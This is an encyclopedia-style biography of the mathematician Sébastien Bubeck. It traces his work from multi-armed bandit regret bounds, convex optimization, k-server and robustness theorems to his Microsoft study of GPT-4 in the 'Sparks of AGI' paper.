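# Sébastien Bubeck: career and main works, from bandit theory to Microsoft and OpenAI

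## Doctorate and Princeton: the multi-armed bandit problem, to 2014

Sébastien Bubeck (born April 16, 1985) is a French-American mathematician and computer scientist who works on machine learning. He received his doctorate from the University of Lille in 2010, taught at Princeton University from 2011 to 2014, and then spent ten years at Microsoft. There he proved theorems about optimization and online algorithms, and later studied and built large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. He was the first author of a much-debated 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4. He moved to OpenAI in 2024 and leads its mathematics team.

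### Cachan and Lille

In a 2018 interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck traced his love of mathematics to the *classes préparatoires*, two years of intensive teaching that prepare French students for the entrance exams of the elite schools. He entered the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan, near Paris, in 2005 and finished a master's degree in mathematics there in 2007. He had hoped to work on the mathematics of the brain, concluded that no such subject existed, and chose machine learning instead.

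From 2007 he was a doctoral student in Lille with SequeL (for "sequential learning"), a team at the French computer science institute INRIA. Rémi Munos of INRIA directed the thesis, *Bandits Games and Clustering Foundations*, and Cristina Butucea of the university co-directed it. The university's record lists two laboratories, the computer science laboratory LIFL and the Laboratoire Paul Painlevé. The first half of the thesis is about bandit problems, and the second is about clustering, which means sorting data points into groups. Bubeck defended it in Paris on June 10, 2010. One of the two referees was Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi of the University of Milan, who soon became Bubeck's co-author.

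### Bandits and regret

"One-armed bandit" is American slang for a slot machine. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a player has K machines and T coins. Each round the player puts a coin into one machine and sees what it pays, but never learns what the others would have paid. The player has to choose between the machine with the best record so far, which earns money now, and another that may turn out to be better. The statistician Herbert Robbins made the problem famous in the 1950s, and for decades, as Bubeck told Microsoft Research, people cited it mainly as an example of how hard a simple question could be. It later became useful in internet advertising, where each visitor to a web page is a round, each ad is an option, and a click is the payoff.

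Regret measures how well the player does. It is the gap between what the best single option would have earned and what the player earned. If g(i,t) is the payoff of option i in round t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and I(t) is the option the player picks, then

R(T) = max over i of E[ Σ g(i,t) − Σ g(I(t),t) ],

where both sums run over the T rounds and E is the average over all the randomness. A player who earns 5,700 where the best machine would have earned 6,000 has a regret of 300. Some regret is unavoidable, so the aim is to make it grow more slowly than T, which drives the average loss per round to zero.

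The problem's difficulty depends on how the payoffs are generated. In the stochastic version, each machine's payoffs are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution, so past payoffs help predict future ones, whereas in the adversarial version they may not. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payoff in each round, possibly out of malice and possibly after watching how the gambler plays.

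Such an owner can predict every move of a player who follows a fixed rule, and so can keep the player's earnings at zero. Whenever the player is about to choose machine 1, the owner makes only machine 2 pay; otherwise, only machine 1 pays. Since one of these two machines pays in every round, one of them must pay at least T/2 in total, so the regret is at least T/2. If the player chooses at random, the owner may know the probabilities but cannot predict each choice, and the regret falls to roughly what it is in an honest casino.

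The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case regret that any strategy can guarantee, as a function of T and K. In 1995 Peter Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved that no strategy can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(TK), even with stochastic payoffs. For example, with K = 10 machines and T = 10,000 rounds, some machine gets at most about 1,000 plays. Suppose every machine pays out with probability 0.5 except one, which pays with probability 0.5 + √(K/T), or about 0.532. After 1,000 plays, the average payoff of a machine with probability 0.5 still has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the player cannot reliably identify the better machine. A player who keeps playing the others loses an average of about 0.032 a round, which adds up to √(TK), or about 316, over 10,000 rounds.

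### The missing logarithm

The strategies known before 2009 came close to this bound without reaching it. EXP3, which the same four researchers designed for adversarial payoffs, had a worst-case regret of order √(TK ln K). UCB1, the standard strategy for stochastic payoffs, had one of order √(TK ln T). Nobody knew whether the lower bound was too weak or the strategies could be improved.

In *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* (2009), Jean-Yves Audibert, a researcher in Paris, and Bubeck, then in the second year of his doctorate, showed that the earlier strategies could be improved on. They gave two new strategies, INF for adversarial payoffs and MOSS for stochastic ones, and proved that both reach a rate of √(TK). With ten options and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the rates compare as follows.

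| Strategy | Payoffs | Worst-case regret, order | K = 10, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | stochastic | √(TK ln T) | 960 |
| EXP3 | adversarial | √(TK ln K) | 480 |
| MOSS | stochastic | √(TK) | 316 |
| INF | adversarial | √(TK) | 316 |

INF keeps most of EXP3's method. Both strategies have to estimate every option's payoff from the payoff of the one they played. They divide that payoff by the probability of having chosen the option, and enter zero for all the others. An option with a 10% chance of being picked and a payoff of 0.5 thus gets an estimate of 5. The estimates are right on average but noisy, especially for options that the player seldom picks.

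The difference lies in how the running totals of these credits become probabilities. EXP3 makes each probability proportional to an exponential function of the total (and mixes in a little uniform sampling). INF, short for "implicitly normalized forecaster", subtracts a common constant C from all the totals and applies an increasing function ψ, called the potential:

probability of option i = ψ(total of i − C), with C chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

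If ψ is an exponential, the algorithm is EXP3. Audibert and Bubeck instead used a power function, with ψ(x) proportional to (−x)^(−q) for some q greater than 1. Some versions add a small term to keep every probability away from zero.

The regret proof adds two terms, one for starting out ignorant, with equal probabilities on every option, and one for the noise in the credits, which accumulates over the rounds. A step size η sets how sharply the probabilities react to the totals, and raising it reduces the first term but increases the second. For the exponential, the terms are of order (ln K)/η and ηKT, and the best choice of η gives a total of order √(TK ln K). For the power with q = 2, they are of order √K/η and η√K·T, and the best η gives a total of order √(TK). The logarithm came from the exponential function, not from the difficulty of the problem. A power falls off more slowly, so an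 option that has dropped far behind keeps a larger share of the plays, and its credits stay less noisy.

MOSS ("minimax optimal strategy in the stochastic case") makes a similar saving by other means. Like UCB1 it gives each option an index, the average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the option with the highest index. In the UCB family the bonus after s plays is of order √(ln t / s) in round t. In MOSS it is

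√( max( ln(T/(Ks)), 0 ) / s ).

In the running example, an option played 100 times gets a MOSS bonus of 0.15, compared with about 0.30 under the UCB form at the end of the game. After 1,000 plays, which is T/K, the MOSS bonus is zero and only the average counts. The smaller bonus gives the player less certainty. With the larger one, the chance that an index understates the true mean is at most about one in 100 million at the end of the game, whatever the number of plays. With MOSS the limit after s plays is (Ks/T)², which is one in 10,000 after 10 plays and one in 100 after 100. That is a sensible trade, because the more often the player has tried an option, the smaller any undetected advantage can be.

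These results are about rates, and the constants in the 2009 proofs were large. The best constant that Audibert and Bubeck reported for INF was 15, which makes its guarantee for the running example about 4,700. The EXP3 guarantee, with a constant of 2.7, is about 1,300. So for ten options the older theorem gives the stronger guarantee, but a guarantee is only an upper limit, and the comparison doesn't show which strategy would do better in play.

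A second limitation appeared when one option was clearly better than the rest. In that case, a good stochastic strategy has a regret that grows only like ln T. MOSS also achieves this, but with an extra factor of K in its bound, and Audibert and Bubeck expected UCB1 to outperform it over long runs with fixed gaps between the options. The INF versions in their main theorem did worse, with regret that stays at the order of √(TK) even when one option always pays 1 and the others always pay 0. A player therefore still had to know whether the rewards were stochastic or adversarial to choose the right strategy.

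### Finding the best option

Regret adds up the player's losses from every bad round, which suits a trial of treatments for a serious disease, where each round is a patient. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream only needs the one it finally sells to be good, however the test versions perform. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, studied this second problem, in which the player experiments for T rounds and then recommends one option. The "simple regret" is the gap between the average payoff of the best option and that of the one recommended.

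Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the cumulative regret a strategy guarantees, the larger the simple regret it must risk. To keep its cumulative regret near ln T, a strategy can play options that look bad only some multiple of ln T times. If the best option has an unlucky start, the strategy drops it and collects little of the data that would correct the mistake. For T = 10,000, ln T is about nine, and nine tosses of a fair coin all come up tails about once in 500 tries, whereas a thousand tosses practically never do. In the long run, the simple regret of a UCB strategy therefore falls no faster than a power of T, while equal sampling makes it fall exponentially. With small or moderate budgets, UCB strategies can still do better, as the same work showed in theory and in simulations.

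Equal sampling, however, wastes plays on clearly inferior options. In *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2010), Audibert, Bubeck and Munos worked out how many plays are needed to find the best one. The number is of order H = Σ 1/Δ(i)², up to a factor logarithmic in K, where Δ(i) is the gap between the best average payoff and that of option i. If nine options each trail the best by 0.1, H is roughly 1,000, and halving the gaps quadruples it.

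They offered two strategies. The first, UCB-E, is a UCB index with a far larger bonus, but to set the bonus well the player must know H, which depends on the very gaps the experiment is supposed to reveal. The second, Successive Rejects, needs no such knowledge. It splits the budget into K − 1 phases, samples all surviving options equally within each phase, and discards the one with the lowest average at the end. By the end of phase k each survivor has had

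n(k) = (1/L) · (T − K)/(K + 1 − k) plays, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

The first 1/2 is a separate term, and the rest is the harmonic series without its 1. For K = 10 and T = 10,000, L is about 2.43. The player tries all ten options 412 times each and drops the worst, then plays the remaining nine 45 more times each, taking them to 457, and drops another. By the end, the last three options reach 1,371 plays each and the last two 2,057. The total is 9,995 plays. Equal sampling would have given every option 1,000 plays, including those that were clearly worse after 400. Successive Rejects uses those plays to compare the close options at the end, which takes the most data.

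The probability of recommending the wrong option falls exponentially in T, and Audibert and colleagues proved that no strategy can do better by more than a logarithmic factor in the exponent. They also simulated seven problems with budgets close to H. In one, the best of 20 options paid out half the time, the other 19 paid out 40% of the time, and the player had 2,000 rounds. Successive Rejects clearly beat both equal sampling and an older elimination method in every problem, but it lost each time to a variant of UCB-E that estimates H as it goes, for which they had no proof. They attributed this to the rigidity of Successive Rejects, which keeps playing an obviously worse option until the phase ends. Alexandra Carpentier and Andrea Locatelli closed the remaining logarithmic gap in 2016 by raising the lower bound to match Successive Rejects, according to a seminar abstract, TIFR's *Best arm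 Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022).

### Prizes, Barcelona and Princeton

The 2009 paper with Audibert won the Best Student Paper Award at COLT, the Conference on Learning Theory. The thesis won the 2010 Jacques Neveu prize for the best French doctorate in probability or statistics. According to the résumé that Bubeck (2017) posted at Microsoft, it also won one of the two second prizes in the 2010 Gilles Kahn award for computer science and a second prize in the 2011 thesis awards of the French artificial intelligence association, AfIA.

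Bubeck spent 2010–11 as a postdoctoral researcher at the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica in Barcelona. In 2011 he became an assistant professor in Princeton's Department of Operations Research and Financial Engineering. He taught engineering statistics to undergraduates and gave graduate courses on optimization, the subject of a book he published in 2015.

The 122-page monograph with Cesa-Bianchi, which the statistician Michael Jordan had suggested that they write, appeared in Bubeck's first Princeton years. By then results on bandits were scattered across statistics, game theory and computer science, and for a long time researchers had not recognized the game-theoretic version as a bandit problem. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi organized the field around regret. They treated the stochastic and adversarial problems as the two extremes and gave each a basic strategy, an upper bound and a matching or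 nearly matching lower bound. They then extended the analysis to players who see side information before choosing (such as a website that has some information about its visitor), to payoffs that depend linearly on the choice, and to curved payoff functions over a continuum of choices. They left out a third classical model, in which each option has a state that changes when the player uses it, because its mathematics is too different.

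The monograph also recast some of Bubeck's own earlier work. In 2011, he, Audibert and Gábor Lugosi had noticed that INF is a case of mirror descent, a general method from convex optimization, the minimization of bowl-shaped functions. This made the proofs much shorter and connected bandits to convex optimization, where he would do most of his work over the following years.

At Princeton, Bubeck returned to the problem of a player who does not know whether the casino is honest. *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) presents a single strategy, SAO, that is close to optimal whether the payoffs are stochastic, as in an honest casino, or adversarial. Its regret grows like a power of ln T in the stochastic case and like √T, up to logarithmic factors, in the adversarial case. The player starts by assuming the casino is honest but keeps checking the options that look bad, in case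 an adversary has changed their payoffs. The hard part was making these checks effective while playing each bad option only about ln T times.

This elaborate construction later turned out to be unnecessary. In a 2019 blog post, *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, Bubeck reported that Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin had proved that the 2009 power-function version of INF handles both cases by itself. Bubeck and Audibert had developed that algorithm three years before Bubeck and Slivkins posed the problem.

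In the fall of 2013 Bubeck was a visiting scientist at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He told Microsoft Research that he fell in love with theoretical computer science there and came to think of it as a second calling after mathematics. He also met Yuval Peres, a probabilist in Microsoft's Theory Group. Peres and his colleagues were already thinking about bandit convex optimization, in which the player chooses from a continuum of options instead of a finite list. Bubeck left Princeton to join them in 2014.

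## Theoretical research at Microsoft, 2014 to 2023

### The Theory Group and convex optimization

In February 2015, Bubeck won a Sloan Research Fellowship in computer science, a $50,000 award for promising early-career scientists. He was by then working in the Theory Group in Redmond, Washington, but Princeton University's *FACULTY AWARD* (2015) still listed him as one of the university's assistant professors.

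Later that year he published *Convex Optimization: Algorithms and Complexity*, a 127-page monograph in the series Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning. "Complexity" in the title means how many times a method must evaluate a function, or its slope, to get close to the minimum. In the 2018 interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck traced the subject to Russian work of the 1970s and 1980s. Arkadi Nemirovski discovered that on smooth functions a method can beat plain gradient descent, which always steps downhill, by reusing slopes computed earlier. Yurii Nesterov turned this into the "momentum" technique that engineers now use to train neural networks, though nobody fully understands why it works there. Bubeck and Yin Tat Lee, an MIT graduate student who came to the Theory Group as an intern, found a geometric way to picture the technique.

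He and Lee also worked with researchers at INRIA on optimization with data spread over many servers, where both communication and computation take time. They found provably optimal methods, whose key technique is randomization, and won a best paper award in 2018 at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference.

### Bandit convex optimization

The problem that had drawn Bubeck to Peres's group is a game played in rounds. In each round, the player picks a point x in an n-dimensional convex region, and an adversary simultaneously picks a convex loss function with values between 0 and 1. The player then learns only the loss at x. Regret is again measured against the best fixed choice.

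The player wants to move downhill, but a single loss value does not show which way is down. In 2004 and 2005, Robert Kleinberg, and Abraham Flaxman and colleagues, addressed this by having the player choose a point a small fixed distance δ from the intended one, in a random direction. The loss observed there, combined with the direction of the step and divided by δ, gives on average the slope of a slightly blurred version of the loss. A small δ makes the estimates noisy, and a large one makes the player miss the intended point by more. For fixed n, these effects add regret of order √T/δ and δT, so the best choice is δ = T^(−1/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4). The gap between this and the known lower bound, √T, remained for a decade. Over 10,000 rounds, the two values are 1,000 and 100.

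In 2015, Bubeck, Ofer Dekel, Tomer Koren and Yuval Peres closed the gap between the known upper and lower bounds on how regret grows with the number of rounds in one-dimensional bandit convex optimization, up to logarithmic factors. *Multi-scale exploration of convex functions and bandit convex optimization* (Bubeck and Eldan, 2015) then did the same for every dimension. Ronen Eldan, a specialist in high-dimensional probability, became one of Bubeck's most frequent collaborators. Their proof first considers an easier game, in which the player knows the distribution of the adversary's losses. If the player can always do well in this game, a minimax theorem guarantees a strategy that does well against any adversary. To do well in the easier game, it is enough for the player to gain information about the best point in proportion to the regret of each round.

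The hard part was showing that such information is always available. Suppose the player expects a convex loss f that is never negative, but the real loss g, also convex, falls below −ε somewhere unknown. Because g is convex, it has to slope down toward the dip, so it also differs from f elsewhere. Without convexity, the dip could be so narrow that a test would almost never hit it. Bubeck and Eldan constructed a way to choose a test point at random so that the probability of detecting the difference shrinks only polynomially as the dimension grows.

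The proof gave a regret bound of order n^11·√T, up to logarithmic factors, but no practical algorithm. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that the result was "both interesting and disappointing". The paper won the best paper award at COLT in 2016.

That summer, with Lee back as an intern, they found an efficient method, described in *Kernel-based methods for bandit convex optimization* (Bubeck, Eldan and Lee, 2016). It estimates a smoothed version of the loss instead of the loss itself. The smoothed loss at each point is an average of the loss at other points, weighted by a function called a kernel, and one observed value of the loss gives an unbiased estimate of this average. But smoothing can shift the minimum, so they needed a kernel for which a small regret on the smoothed loss implies a small regret on the real one.

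Their kernel moves each point x part of the way toward a random point Z, to (1 − λ)Z + λx. They chose Z to have the same distribution as (1 − λ)Z + λX, where X comes from the probability distribution that the strategy currently recommends. Convexity then keeps the real regret below 1/λ times the smoothed one. If X is a coin toss with values 1 and −1, then Z is a "Bernoulli convolution", an object that Paul Erdős studied in the 1930s. The leading expert on these was Peres, who sat next door. (The final algorithm uses a Gaussian approximation to Z, which is easier to control.)

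This algorithm runs in polynomial time and has a regret of order n^9.5·√T, again up to logarithms. That settles the dependence on T, but the power of n is very high. In ten dimensions, the bound falls below T, the worst regret possible, only after 10^19 rounds. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that the right power is 1.5, although they thought it quite plausible that it was 1, which would match the best lower bound. *Improved Regret for Zeroth-Order Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2020) improved the dependence on n with simpler geometry.

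### Servers and convex bodies

In the k-server problem, which Mark Manasse, Lyle McGeoch and Daniel Sleator introduced in 1988, an algorithm controls k servers, such as repair crews in a city. Requests arrive one at a time, each at some location, and the algorithm must send a server there before it sees the next request. The goal is to minimize the total distance the servers travel, whereas a bandit player can switch options without penalty.

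Always sending the nearest crew can work very badly. If the requests alternate between two neighboring streets, one crew runs back and forth forever while the others stand idle. The competitive ratio measures such failures by dividing the distance the crews travel under the algorithm, in the worst case, by the distance they would travel under the best plan made in hindsight.

Manasse and his colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm can have a ratio below k, and conjectured that k is always achievable. Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński (2026) proved the conjecture in *The k-server conjecture is true*. They had solved the three-server case themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then derived a proof for any k.

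Bubeck worked on the randomized version, in which the algorithm may make random choices and the requests do not depend on them. When all distances are equal, randomization lowers the best ratio for 100 servers from 100 to about 5.2, and the general formula for k servers is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The randomized k-server conjecture was that a ratio of order log k is possible in every space.

Bubeck worked on the problem with Michael Cohen and Aleksander Mądry of MIT, and Yin Tat Lee and James Lee of the University of Washington. Their paper, *k-server via multiscale entropic regularization* (2017), used mirror descent, the method that had simplified the analysis of INF. Their algorithm runs on trees whose distances shrink from one level to the next, because random trees of this kind can approximate the distances in any space of n points, on average, to within a factor of order log n. It moves fractions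 of servers continuously through the tree toward each request, guided by a "multiscale entropy", a function that takes every level of the tree into account.

The resulting ratio is on the order of (log k)² on these trees, whatever their size, and (log k)²·log n on any space of n points. The work appeared in 2018 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

*The Randomized k-Server Conjecture Is False!* (Bubeck, Coester and Rabani, 2022) constructed spaces of k + 1 points in which every randomized algorithm has a ratio of at least order (log k)². This disproved both the k-server conjecture and a closely related conjecture for a more general problem called metrical task systems, which Bubeck had described in the 2018 interview as still to be proved. Before this result, it was natural to see the extra logarithms as a weakness of the method.

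With k servers on k + 1 points, exactly one point is empty, and it is easier to follow this hole than the servers. A request at the hole forces it to move. In the basic construction, requests drive the hole from one side of a ring to the other, along either of two routes. Suppose the middle stretch of each route is 100 steps long. The adversary tosses a coin 100 times, and each time pushes the hole one step forward if it is on the route that the coin selects. Wherever the hole is, it advances about 50 steps on average. By chance the coin will have favored one route, and the other will have come up only about 46 times. The adversary now forces the hole to finish on that less-used route, where 54 steps remain. An algorithm without foresight therefore pays about 104, while a planner with hindsight takes this route from the start and pays 100. (The first stretch of the ring keeps the routes far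 enough apart that switching between them saves nothing.)

Bubeck and colleagues then replaced every edge of the ring with a smaller copy of the whole figure, and repeated this w times. With rings of the right size, each level raises the ratio from C to roughly C + √C, so w levels bring it to order w². In a more compact version of the construction, the number of points grows only exponentially in w, which makes w of order log k and the ratio of order (log k)².

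The paper won a best paper award at STOC in 2023. It also settled the worst case for metrical task systems at order (log n)², where the lower bound had not improved since 1987. A gap remains for k servers in large spaces because the 2018 upper bound has an extra factor of log n. The counterexample also leaves open a weaker conjecture, that some fixed power of log k is enough in every metric space.

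Convex body chasing is a continuous relative of these problems. An algorithm moves a point through d-dimensional space, and at each step it must place the point in a new convex set before later sets are revealed. Joel Friedman and Nathan Linial posed the problem in the early 1990s and found an algorithm with a bounded competitive ratio in two dimensions. In 2018 Bubeck, Yin Tat Lee, Yuanzhi Li and Mark Sellke proved that a bounded ratio is possible in any dimension, though their ratio grew exponentially with d. By 2020 Sellke, and separately C. J. Argue and colleagues, had reduced the growth to linear.

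### The law of robustness

In 2018 Bubeck was wary of the excitement about AI and told Microsoft Research that he worried about a culture built on claims with no mathematical basis. He preferred long-standing open problems, even those whose solutions had no immediate use, because solving them requires new tools.

By 2019 he and his colleagues were trying to prove theorems about adversarial examples, inputs that a neural network misclassifies after a tiny change. *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) gives the example of an image of a giraffe that a network labels a gerbil. They realized that this weakness was connected to the size of the network, which was itself puzzling. Fitting n data points should take only about n adjustable parameters, just as n equations need n unknowns, yet engineers routinely used many more. Bubeck, Li and Dheeraj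 Nagaraj conjectured that two-layer networks need the extra parameters to fit the data smoothly. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a version of this conjecture for almost any kind of model.

The measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. The theorem concerns n independent examples, each with an input x of d numbers and a label y between −1 and 1, and a family of models with p parameters. It makes three assumptions:

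- The output changes in a controlled way as the parameters change, and no parameter is larger than some power of n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that each do. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If f has Lipschitz constant L and average E[f], the probability that f(x) differs from E[f] by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.
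- The labels contain noise of variance σ² that nobody could predict from the inputs.

A model whose mean squared error on the examples is σ² − ε or less must have memorized some of the noise. With high probability, every such model f in the family satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithms. The bound holds for all the models at once, so the training method makes no difference.

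The proof is a counting argument. Suppose that each label is a coin toss, 1 or −1, and fix a single model with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. The model's output is nearly constant, so either the inputs where it equals 1 or those where it equals −1 have a total probability below about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the examples have each label, so the chance that this model fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The family contains infinitely many models, but rounding the parameters to a fine grid leaves only about exp(p), ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L². Equivalently, L must be at least about √(nd/p).

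The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are all far apart, so a model can place a smooth bump of the right height at each data point. Storing the points and their labels takes n(d + 1) parameters, and the model's Lipschitz constant stays near 1.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels. Ignoring constant factors, a model with p = n parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √784 = 28. On data scaled so that typical inputs are about one unit apart, a function with slope 28 can go from −1 to 1 within 0.07 units. With a million parameters, the bound is about 7. For the bound to be near 1, p must be near nd, which is about 47 million.

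These sizes are necessary for robustness but do not guarantee it. A network with 47 million parameters can be as fragile as a small one, and the theorem does not show that ordinary training finds the smooth solution. The Lipschitz constant also measures only the model's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can fit its data with an exponentially small average squared slope, so the bound does not show that a typical image is easy to attack.

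The law is also hard to apply to real images, because images of digits do not fill all 784 dimensions and their labels contain little noise. Bubeck and Sellke partly addressed the first problem by showing that if the data lie on a surface with enough positive curvature, the law holds with the surface's dimension in place of d. They suggested treating the few percent of images that good models get wrong as noise, and believed that some version of the law holds without noise.

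Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with experiments, a comparison they called "highly speculative". Mądry and colleagues had trained networks of various sizes to resist small changes to MNIST images. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. Estimates of the effective dimension of MNIST are slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke used a range of 15 to 150, which puts nd between 1 and 10 million, and judged this far more accurate than the old rule that p should be about n, the number of training images, which is 60,000 for MNIST. That holds for the 3 million figure, but 200,000, where accuracy jumped, is closer to 60,000 than to a million. The experiments also measured accuracy on new images, whereas the theorem is about fitting the training data, and they limited how much each pixel could change instead of the overall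 distance between the original and altered images.

The same reasoning suggested that a robust model for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness on it had at most about a billion, so Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that existing networks were too small to be robust.

A developer can get around the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, before the model memorizes noise. In earlier experiments, this had already improved robustness. Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the law. The law holds only if the size of the parameters is limited, because a three-layer network with huge weights can encode a vast number of functions in a single parameter. The theorem therefore does not cover two-layer networks with weights of any size, which the original conjecture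 allowed.

Other researchers have since relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the inputs but proves a weaker bound. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other cases, models with several outputs and examples that depend on one another.

The paper was one of six to win an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2021. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Award Recipients*, the program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), praised its "simple and elegant" theory and its testable prediction for ImageNet. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that robustness "seems like a prerequisite to generalization" (good performance on new data), but the theorem does not establish this.

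### The Machine Learning Foundations group

The Theory Group split in 2017. Bubeck wrote in a blog post, *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Optimization* (2017), that some members had formed an Algorithms group. He, Dekel, Peres, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Ilya Razenshteyn and Lin Xiao made up the new Machine Learning and Optimization group, which Lee had recently left. This group was part of Microsoft Research AI, a new organization under Eric Horvitz.

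Bubeck was a program chair of COLT in 2018 and served on the editorial board of the Journal of the ACM, which published the kernel paper in 2021. His profile at Microsoft Research also lists a best paper award at the 2018 conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT), without the paper's title.

By March 2023 Bubeck was leading another group in Redmond, Machine Learning Foundations. The profile does not include the group's founding date or founder. Eldan joined as a principal researcher. On his Microsoft Research page, he wrote that he hoped to use high-dimensional probability to uncover the principles behind the success of deep learning. Eldan, Yin Tat Lee and Yuanzhi Li were among Bubeck's co-authors on the GPT-4 study that appeared in March 2023.

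## Language models at Microsoft: GPT-4 and the phi models, 2022 to 2024

### From proofs to experiments

Before he saw GPT-4, Bubeck was trying to prove that language models cannot reason. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had struck him as a skilled imitator of the web. In 2021 OpenAI announced DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and showed its picture of an avocado-shaped chair. In a 2025 podcast with Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, Bubeck recalled this as the first time he saw some understanding in such a model, because it had merged two concepts. He still thought reasoning was out of reach, and he spent a year on a theorem about autoregressive transformers, the networks behind GPT-3, which write one word at a time based on the words already there.

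When Bubeck had something to show, he met Lee and Bill Gates and brought a question that he argued no language model could answer. Gates had recently seen OpenAI's GPT-4, then unreleased, at a dinner at his house, and suggested trying the question on it. GPT-4 solved it immediately. Lee was choosing a few Microsoft researchers to study the model in secret, and Bubeck was the first he brought in.

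On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), in the month of GPT-4's release, Bubeck called existing machine learning tools "almost irrelevant" to models like GPT-4. He said those tools suit a well-defined task, such as telling cats from dogs, whereas a language model trains on a bit of everything and gains new abilities as the model and its data grow. He cited Google's models, which could do a little arithmetic at 8 billion parameters, translate at 60 billion and explain jokes at 500 billion.

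Bubeck wanted to study this emergence as physicists study matter, and called the approach the "physics of AI". He compared GPT-4 to a waterfall that flows in summer and freezes in winter, and argued that nobody could work out the phases of water by staring at one. In his view, researchers need controlled experiments on small networks with clean data, and then toy mathematical models simple enough to analyze, even if the analysis is not fully rigorous. His talk *Physics of AI* gave an example of each.

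The experiment was LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), a 2022 study of how transformers learn to solve simple systems of linear equations. Bubeck said on the podcast that a network trained only on systems with three variables failed on systems with four or five, but a network trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia could solve them. He thought the variety of the data had forced the second network to learn more general principles. He suspected that something similar had happened in GPT-4, and that becoming intelligent was the only way to make sense of such varied data. He called this a reasonable hypothesis that might take decades to settle.

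The toy model involved a threshold unit, which ignores inputs below some value b and otherwise outputs x − b. Bubeck and several interns analyzed how a two-layer network learns such a unit, and linked the unit's emergence to instability in training. Training repeatedly moves the parameters downhill by a step size η times the slope. In a bowl with curvature a, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa, so if a is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. In the toy model, the network learned the threshold only when it trained near this limit, called the "edge of stability", although engineers usually try to remove such instability.

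### Testing GPT-4

In the fall of 2022, Microsoft's researchers received a version of GPT-4 that was still in development and handled only text. Everyone with access signed a nondisclosure agreement, and a small group met on Fridays to compare findings. Fourteen researchers, including Lee and Eric Horvitz, the former head of Microsoft Research AI, wrote up the results in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023). The paper came out in March, when OpenAI released the model, and argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

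*Sparks* took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement, which describes it as a very general mental capability that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. *Sparks* cites the statement from a 1997 editorial, which the critical podcast *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023) singled out.

The team avoided standard benchmarks because most were too easy for GPT-4 and because its training data, which OpenAI had not revealed, might have included the answers. Google had put a hidden code into its BIG-bench test suite so that developers could detect such leaks, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Exams for people had a different flaw. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website that offers mock Amazon programming interviews, but Bubeck considered it misleading to conclude that Amazon could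 hire it. Interviews do not test whether a candidate can remember work from one day to the next, which GPT-4 could not do.

The researchers made up tasks that they thought nobody had put online. Bubeck woke one night and asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that mathematicians use for diagrams. The code produced an oval body with four rectangular legs, a mane and a yellow triangle for a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had memorized a unicorn. They deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a new session of GPT-4 to add a horn. It put the horn on the head, according to This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*. This follow-up is better evidence than the drawing, because a memorized picture would not have shown where to put the horn on the altered animal.

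In another test, Bubeck asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The answer from ChatGPT, the older system, was to balance the nail on the bottle and put the eggs on the nail. GPT-4's answer was to lay the book flat, arrange the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and then add the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, point up.

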